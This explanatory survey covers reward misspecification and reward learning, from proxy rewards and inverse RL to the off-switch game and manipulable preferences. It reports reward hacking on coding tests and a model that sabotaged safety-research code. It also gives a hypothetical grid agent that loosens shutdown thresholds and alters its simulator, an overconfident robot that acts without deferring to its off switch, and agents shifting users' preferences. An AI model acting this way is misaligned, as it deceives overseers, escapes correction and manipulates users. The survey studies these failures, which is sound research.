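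The theorem therefore supports a conditional warning about extremely capable maximisers but does not estimate the risk from present-day systems. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when a system is safe if its designers stop training early and then deploy it with fixed parameters, as is common.

### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward, which a program computes, can also be a wrong proxy. It is correct if the goal is to produce the number in an answer key and the key is right. More often, the check covers only part of the goal. A programmer wants software that works on every reasonable input, but a test suite tries only some of them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes programmatic verifiers as proxies, along with human annotations and AI labels.

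Random errors in a check mostly weaken the training signal, but an agent can learn to exploit an error that follows a pattern. Suppose a model attempts an honest solution 99.9% of the time and passes the tests in 30% of those attempts. The other 0.1% of the time, it uses a trick that always passes. If each round of training multiplies each method's probability by a factor proportional to its pass rate, the ratio of tricks to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.33 per round. After six rounds, the model uses the trick in about 58% of attempts, so the check is wrong about most responses, up from one in a thousand at the start. Real training can also improve the honest solutions, which would slow this down.

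Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the rate among the others may be much lower. The audit does not show how common such errors are in training, but a model trained on tests like these would lose reward for correct answers.

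In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in programming environments from the company's production training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

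A faulty check may therefore cause problems beyond bad code. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable and told the model about the cheats beforehand.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust. A designer who compares models by a similar score could easily choose the one that is better at cheating.

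### Limiting the optimisation

One response is to accept that the proxy is imperfect and keep the agent close to behaviour the designer already knows. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can work. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. If we measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

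χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visit counts, scaled to add up to 1, differ from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true improvement is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. The result also requires the agent to avoid any action that the base policy never takes in the same state.

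Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. They compared a χ² penalty on visit counts with the usual method for language models, which penalises differences in action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The table shows the median true return over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
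|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, which gives a single response, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visit counts, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters.

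Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every task. The penalty on actions prevented this but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. In the glucose task, an agent controls a simulated patient's insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the agent's actions only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on how often the agent visits each state accounts for this because the agent reaches different states.

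These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength another way. The theory suggests a value, but it depends on r, which the designer must also estimate. Staying close to the base policy can also rule out much better behaviour. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

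Stopping early has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score their language models reached at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like ending training sooner. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy weakly enough can still improve on uninformed behaviour, even if the proxy carries very little information about the designer's wishes. The designer can't learn from their proof which proxy to use or when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score could show when to stop, but in practice the designer needs separate evidence, such as fresh human ratings.

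The designer can also improve the proxy as its faults appear, for instance by adding tests or asking people for more feedback. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually fix a failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that a capable agent has too many other ways to fail for anyone to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Protecting the simulator would stop that trick, but the agent would still have a reason to look for another.

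In the Anthropic study, preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though it kept cheating. The researchers think this instruction changes what the model learns when it is rewarded for a cheat. But the faulty check remains, so the designer still gets code that passes the tests without doing the job.

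## Inferring the reward from people and acting while unsure of it

A designer who keeps correcting a faulty proxy reward is already using people's reactions as evidence of what they want. Reward learning makes such evidence the main source of the reward. The designer collects demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain them. The designer no longer has to specify a correct reward, but the algorithm needs assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

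### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy, or examples of someone following it, and looks for a reward function that makes the policy optimal. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a good policy given a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gives three algorithms for inferring the reward. Two need the complete policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed histories.

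The reward must make the observed action in each state worth at least as much as any other action:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for any behaviour, because every action then has value 0. Many other rewards pass too. Suppose we watch someone clean a floor whenever it is dirty, in the two-state house with γ = 0.9. Let c be the reward for cleaning and k the reward for each step on a clean floor, with 0 for waiting on a dirty one. Cleaning is optimal when c + 4.74k ≥ 0. The original values, c = −1 and k = 1, satisfy this condition, but so do c = 5 and k = −1, which describe a person who enjoys cleaning and mildly dislikes a clean floor.

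Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, because a person's real reward may not be the one that maximizes this margin.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as an expert demonstrator, as measured by the expert's own reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. It works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time spent on a clean floor. If the agent matches the expert's expected total of every feature, it earns the same expected return whatever the weights are. However, matching the expert does not let the agent outperform people or work somewhere new, so designers often want the reward itself.

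### Telling aims from mistakes

Real people don't always choose the best action. A common model assumes they follow a softmax policy, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. In the house with β = 1, an owner with the original rewards would clean a dirty floor about 66% of the time, because cleaning is worth 0.65 more than waiting. With the zero reward, the owner would clean it 50% of the time, so the data can now rule out the zero reward.

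The softmax model treats mistakes as random, and it makes expensive ones rare. Human mistakes often follow a pattern instead. Suppose the owner cleans every day except Sunday. Perhaps they forget on Sundays, or perhaps they like the floor left alone that day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour:

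π = p(R).

The planner p contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias, but an observer sees only the policy π. For any reward, some planner turns it into π, so the observer can learn nothing about the person's reward R from π without assumptions about p.

Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

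- The reward is zero, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action the person takes and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They also show that putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner reverses any sensible explanation. The behaviour stays the same and the program barely gets longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish an owner who wants a clean floor and sometimes forgets from one who wants a dirty floor and nearly always fails to get it. Watching the owner in more houses may not help, because the planner could be just as perverse there.

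The result depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. They acknowledge that people routinely judge one another's aims and often agree, which they attribute to shared normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Asking the owner still requires such assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour and the order of questions can change what people say about their values. But a modest assumption, such as that people who say they forgot usually did forget, would settle the question about Sundays.

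### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge two results than to demonstrate a good one. The usual model of their choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is 50% when R(A) and R(B) are equal, 73% when R(A) is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and just over 99% when it is higher by 5. If A and B are histories, R(A) and R(B) are their returns. The algorithm chooses the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, typically fits a reward model like this and then trains the chatbot to score well on it.

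Preference data can contradict the formula. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies a reward difference of 1 for each pair. The difference between A and C is then 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no reward function fits all three results.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards would remain indistinguishable under each kind of evidence, even with unlimited data. If a person compares all possible stretches of history and errs exactly as the formula predicts, the comparisons determine the whole reward function, except for steps that can never happen. If the person compares only complete histories from the starting state, some potential-based shaping remains undetected, but this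 is harmless.

A person who never errs gives the agent less information about the reward than one who sometimes does. Suppose three results are worth 0, 5 and 10. A person who never errs always picks the higher of any two, and would do the same if the middle result were worth 1 or 9, so the agent can't tell whether getting the middle result for certain is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person picks the best result over the middle one 99% of the time if the middle is worth 5, but only 73% if it is worth 9, so the agent can infer the size of the difference from the error rate. This works only if people's errors have the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real data are unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

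Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the designer will use the reward. Most of the sources they study are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, although noiseless comparisons are not. Finding one for a new environment is harder. In the two-state house, a reward of about 3.74 for cleaning and 0 for a clean floor predicts the same 66% as the original rewards. An agent that learns these rewards will correctly clean the floor. But if the dog now dirties a clean floor with probability 0.95, leaving the floor dirty is optimal under the original rewards, while the agent will still clean because the learned rewards are for the act itself.

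Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. When rewards may depend on the next state, many kinds of data place no limit on the average reward of an action whose effects differ in the new environment. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Raters with hidden differences

Comparisons usually come from many people, and the reward model is trained without information about who made each one or what they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that raters prefer it to the other options.

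In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%. On average it is worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2,

so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

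More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If the grant were worth only +2 to low-income users, every user would make the same choices, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone. The fit does agree with the average in easier cases, such as when the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every option.

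A Borda count can also rank one option above another that most raters prefer. Suppose three raters prefer A to B and B to C, while two prefer B to C and C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A, and the reward for A is about 1.24 higher than for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first option | Prediction from the fitted reward |
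|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each of the others head to head, yet B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. B may still be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The result's dependence on C is more awkward, because A would have come first if the comparisons had not included C. In chatbot training, the options are whatever responses people compare, and they change as the model changes.

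Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, the average preference rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. For a model that scored each response by the low end of its distribution, the figure was 13.4%. That model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them. Using the lowest scores suits harmful requests, but in matters of taste it would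 give too much weight to whoever dislikes a response most.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also keep a probability for each candidate reward function and take all of them into account when it acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to a reward the designer has written, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume the designer chose the proxy R̃ because it led to good behaviour in the training environment M̃, which says little about other environments. Bayes' rule gives

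P(R | R̃, M̃) ∝ P(R̃ | R, M̃) P(R), with P(R̃ | R, M̃) ∝ exp(β J_R(π̃)).

Here P(R) is the agent's prior belief, π̃ is the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and J_R(π̃) is the return of that behaviour if R is the true reward. The probabilities of all the proxies the designer might have written must add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible proxies, which lead to behaviours X and Y. Under one candidate reward, X earns 3 and Y earns 1, so with β = 1 a designer with this reward in mind would write the proxy for X 88% of the time. Under another candidate, both behaviours earn 2, so the designer would write each proxy half the time. If the candidates start equally likely and the designer writes the proxy for X, the probability of the first candidate rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

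The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of grass, dirt, lava and a target. The designer wants a robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but the training map contains no lava. Behaviour on that map earns the same return whatever reward lava carries, so the written reward gives the robot no evidence about lava's true value, and its belief about that value stays at the prior.

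The robot's next action depends on how it uses this belief. Suppose crossing a square of dirt is worth −1, and a square of lava is equally likely to be worth +8, −1 or −10. A shortcut crosses two squares of lava and three of dirt, while a detour crosses nine of dirt. Lava is worth −1 on average, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −5 and the detour −9. A robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. But in the worst case the shortcut is worth −23, so a robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour.

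The robot is cautious because it plans for the worst case, one of several risk-averse rules described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023). In the Lavaland experiments, the robot avoided lava even when the designer had not built an indicator for it and the robot had to rely on raw observations. The drawback is that a robot that avoids all unfamiliar ground will also walk around a harmless new carpet.

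### A game between a person and a robot

In inverse reward design, the designer finishes communicating before the robot acts. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell describe a game in which a person and a robot both act over time. They receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

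The best way to teach a robot can differ from the best way to act alone. Suppose an owner has time to clean one room today, and the robot will decide whether to clean the kitchen on each of the next six days. A clean bedroom is worth 3 to every owner. Half of owners value a clean kitchen at 2, and the other half want the kitchen left alone, so cleaning it is worth −2 to them. An owner acting alone would clean the bedroom either way, and the robot would learn nothing. In the game, an owner who wants a clean kitchen can clean it today instead. The owner loses 1 today, but the robot learns to clean the kitchen on the next six days, which is worth 12. If the owner cleans the bedroom, the robot knows to leave the kitchen alone.

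The signal works only if the owner and the robot both understand it. An owner who wants a clean kitchen but cleans the bedroom out of habit will mislead the robot for six days.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used a smaller game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the person allow or stop it. Switching off is worth 0. Let U be the value of the act, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Then

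value of acting = E[U], and value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)].

A person who knows the act's value, U, allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4, and stopping the act is worth 0. Acting without deferring then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, while deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot prefers to let the person control the off switch because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks. If the robot were certain of U, it would gain nothing by deferring.

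Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 15 = 6 − 12e,

which is still better than acting or switching off as long as e is below one half. A more confident robot is less patient. If it thinks the act is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 7.5 and deferring is worth 9 − 10.5e, so it defers only if the person errs less than about 14% of the time. This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. A surgeon's assistant who knows the anatomy better than a distracted surgeon might do more good by not waiting for permission.

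But the robot may be confident because its prior leaves out the true reward. Suppose its programmers considered only two values for the act, +10 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4. The robot then estimates that acting is worth 6.8 and that deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time is worth 6.46, because in its model the person can only block a good act. It therefore acts, even if the act is really worth −15. If the person reached for the switch first, the robot would treat this as a mistake.

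Learning cannot correct this error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann note, citing work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, that a wrong model of the human reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. The off-switch game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into a robot, but it makes safety depend on the prior, and a designer who cannot write down the right reward may also fail to write down a set of rewards that contains it.

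### Repairing a proxy with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid asking the designer for a prior. The designer writes one proxy, and the method learns a correction g for each step:

R̂(s, a, s′) = R̃(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The method trains an agent on the current reward. People then say whether they prefer its behaviour or that of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human drivers. The method uses their answers to update g, then repeats the process. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, but its behaviour must differ from the agent's in a way that shows people what has gone wrong.

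When the proxy ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, the correction can either raise one reward or lower the other. Suppose the proxy gives 6 to cars that block a motorway ramp and 4 to ordinary driving, but people prefer ordinary driving. Either adding 3 to ordinary driving or subtracting 3 from blocking would fix the order. The method favours subtracting, because many cases of reward hacking come from a proxy that overrates something bad. Adding would also risk teaching the agent to copy the reference policy's mediocre habits. Where the proxy already matches people's preferences, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

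The researchers tested the repair on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. In all four, it produced policies that beat the reference policy, and it matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch or repaired the proxy in other ways. Each result was an average over only three runs. In the glucose task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse, so the repair had not removed every flaw.

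A computer generated the preferences in these experiments from the true reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The experiments therefore did not test the method against the hidden differences or systematic mistakes described above, although some extra tests added more noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on how far each history falls short of optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption when people compare entire histories.

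### Combining several kinds of feedback

People can also stop a robot or correct its path. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats these signals as comparisons. An emergency stop means staying put is better than what the robot was about to do, and a correction means the new path is better than the old one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights.

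With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions the most, because one demonstration ranks a path above every alternative from the same starting point, while a comparison ranks only two paths. With unlimited feedback, comparisons were the most informative, since they can rank two bad paths or paths with different starting points. How the designer picks the comparisons also matters. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops usually happened just before the robot entered lava, whereas most pairs of paths hardly differed in their contact with it.

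Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment may leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose that in one building every minute saved means crossing exactly one metre of wet floor. People's choices there show whether they find the trade worthwhile, but not how much they value time or dislike wet floors. A second building, with a fast, dry corridor, would separate the two preferences.

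Their algorithm therefore picks a varied set of environments before it picks the feedback. In tests on 50 layouts per domain, rewards learned this way led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour on the fifth of layouts that were held out. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. However, the algorithm relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward and gives perfect feedback. The tests show which evidence would be most useful, but a designer who is still working out what they want cannot give that feedback.

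### Whether there is one correct reward to find

An agent with a probability for each candidate reward usually assumes that exactly one candidate is true. In the off-switch game, the act is worth either +10 or −15, and the person knows which. The same numbers could instead describe a disagreement, in which the act is worth +10 to 60% of people and −15 to the other 40%. If the robot lets a randomly chosen person decide, that person allows the act 60% of the time. But the act is worth 0 on average to the population whoever allows it, so deferring is also worth 0, instead of the 6 it is worth when the person knows the one true reward. The person at the switch knows what they want, but that doesn't settle what the robot should do for everyone.

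More data can hide the disagreement between raters. An agent that applied the Bradley–Terry formula to enough comparisons about the Pell Grant would become almost certain that leaving it out is better by 1.39, a number that describes neither group of students. If the agent instead learned a distribution of scores for each response, the spread would remain no matter how much data it collected, because the spread reflects differences between raters.

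Another option is to let people say they cannot rank two results. Drago and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such an answer. The person may lack information, in which case a single true reward could still exist, or the objectives may really conflict. Their method handles conflict by inferring a separate reward for each objective. With one plausible choice of settings, a drive that scores 3 higher on speed and 3 lower on safety than another gets the answer "incomparable" about 95% of the time, while a drive that scores 3 higher on both gets a clear preference about 88% of the time. The agent can then be uncertain about each reward without assuming that the rewards combine into one.

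A designer can still define a single reward, for instance as the average value to everyone. The Pell Grant then has an average value that the agent can be uncertain about. But choosing the average over a Borda count, or over the interests of whoever is worst off, is a judgement about fairness that the raters' comparisons do not determine. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* similarly argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly adopts some rule for collective decisions. Using the average also requires knowing how strongly each person feels on a common scale, and the average has to remain the right target even if people's preferences change while the agent is learning them.

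## Reward functions that change and that the agent can influence

People's preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A cleaning robot's owner may care more about dirt after having a baby, and the best the robot can do is adapt. But the agent's own actions can also change preferences, for instance if the robot persuades its owner that a little dirt is healthy. The robot can then earn more reward by changing what its owner wants instead of cleaning the floor.

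Even when a person's preferences change without the agent's influence, the designer has to choose whether their earlier or later judgement counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to disregard one of her two wishes. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her unhealthy habits, and she ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

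### The dynamic-reward MDP

A dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has five parts: the states S, the actions A, a set Θ of states of mind the person can be in, a transition function, and a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each state of mind θ. The transition function

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind together. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one θ.

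A state of mind includes anything about a person that affects how they judge a step, such as beliefs, moods and preferences. Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from a person in that state. For example, someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another. Whether this counts as a change of reward depends on whether the method can separate hunger from taste in food.

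Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing each policy with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the agent always does nothing. A policy influences the reward if it changes the probabilities of the paths that θ can take over time. If no policy changes them, the reward only drifts. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the reward, even if only as a side effect.

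"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. Researchers studying the influence of social media feeds have compared them with reverse-chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example, Bob starts in his natural state of mind. An AI system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. His rewards are as follows.

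| Bob's state of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the agent maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he judges it at each step. Over two steps, showing the content both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing it every time earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

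The best policy is never to show the content if we judge only by his natural rewards, and always to show it if we judge only by his influenced rewards. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reachable reward function, as is the case here.

Raising natural Bob's penalty only delays the problem. A defender of moment-by-moment satisfaction could say that −100 must be too small if the change is really so bad, but even at −1,000, influence is worthwhile by that measure once the horizon reaches 13 steps. Natural Bob could keep raising the penalty as the horizon grows, but influenced Bob could raise his own numbers in response.

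The rewards also don't determine which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same rewards, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

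### Adding the state of mind to the state

The designer can turn Bob's problem into an ordinary MDP by adding his state of mind to the state, as with the floor owner's changing taste. If the reward for each step is R_θ and the horizon is long enough, the optimal policy influences Bob.

This solution depends on the designer choosing to score each step by Bob's view at that step. The designer could use the same enlarged state but always apply natural Bob's rewards, whatever Bob currently thinks. This is also a valid MDP, and its optimal policy never shows him the content. Carroll and colleagues prove that an MDP can represent any way of scoring a complete course of events, if the state contains the whole history and the agent receives the score at the end. The designer can therefore encode any choice about whose evaluation counts by enlarging the state, but still has to make that choice.

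Scoring each step by the person's current view can lead to a policy that every version of the person opposes. Suppose the person's natural self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while their influenced self assigns 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, however, influencing twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 when the current self scores each step, compared with 15 for doing nothing throughout. Subtracting 20 from all the influenced self's rewards removes the incentive for influence without changing how that self ranks three-step policies. The incentive therefore depends on comparing the sizes of the two selves' rewards, and each self's rankings of equal-length histories can't show whether that comparison is right.

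### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R_θ(t) is the reward for step t as judged in state of mind θ, θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, and θ_H is their final state of mind. P₀ is a probability under the inaction policy, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged in state of mind θ. The agent maximises the expected value of each sum.

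| Objective | Formula | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R_θₜ(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Σₜ R_θ_H(t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Initial | Σₜ R_θ₀(t) | Changing the person should bring no gain | Can lock preferences in or drive people away from them |
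| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R_θ(t) | Respects changes that would happen anyway | Gives up on better changes and can still cause harmful ones |
| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R_θₜ(t), with θ evolving as under π₀ | Forbids influence outright | Often permits little but inaction |
| Myopic | R_θₜ(t), one step at a time | An agent that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit it | Still influences people when this pays at once, and is less capable |
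| Privileged | Σₜ R_θ⋆(t) | One state of mind, θ⋆, may judge correctly | Someone must choose θ⋆, and serving it can lead away from it |
| ParetoUD | EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ, with no such policy better for one self and at least as good for all | No self should end up worse off because the system exists | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective gives the agent the most freedom to manipulate. In Bob's case, influencing him is optimal even with one step, because after seeing the content he would score that step at 100, whereas without that influence he would score doing nothing at 10.

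Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks approximates real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. In RLHF, a rater judges a response after reading it, which resembles final reward if each token counts as a step and myopic reward if the whole response is one step. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising long conversations against them resembles initial reward. These comparisons are loose. Among other things, they assume that the data reveal each person's state of mind, whereas real training data mix the judgements of many people in many moods.

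### Why initial preferences are not a safe anchor

An agent can score every outcome by the person's initial preferences, so that later changes of mind don't affect the scores. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content forever. If he happened to stop believing it, the agent would influence him to believe it again. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob may repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

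Carroll and colleagues describe a similar lock-in in a cooking game. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the player starts out enjoying only plate deliveries, a robot that maximises this initial preference has a reason to stop them from ever delivering an onion. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block plate deliveries until the player learns to enjoy delivering onions, because each soup then gives them three enjoyable deliveries rather than one.

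The initial-reward objective can also drive people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life. Under the initial-reward objective, the assistant should still keep pushing him to write, although he would rate each step of that life at −10. The policy would be the same however low his rating was.

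The natural-shifts objective, which uses the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, doesn't help either. His ambition would have persisted if the assistant had done nothing, so under this objective the assistant should still push him into poetry.

### Approval from every possible self

The ParetoUD objective (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence only if the person would consider the policy at least as good as inaction in every reachable state of mind. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent chooses one that it cannot improve as judged from one state of mind without making it worse as judged from another.

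This objective works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The agent can encourage either choice. Cook-Taylor and teacher-Taylor disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think either is better than staying stuck. The agent may therefore encourage either career, though the objective doesn't determine which.

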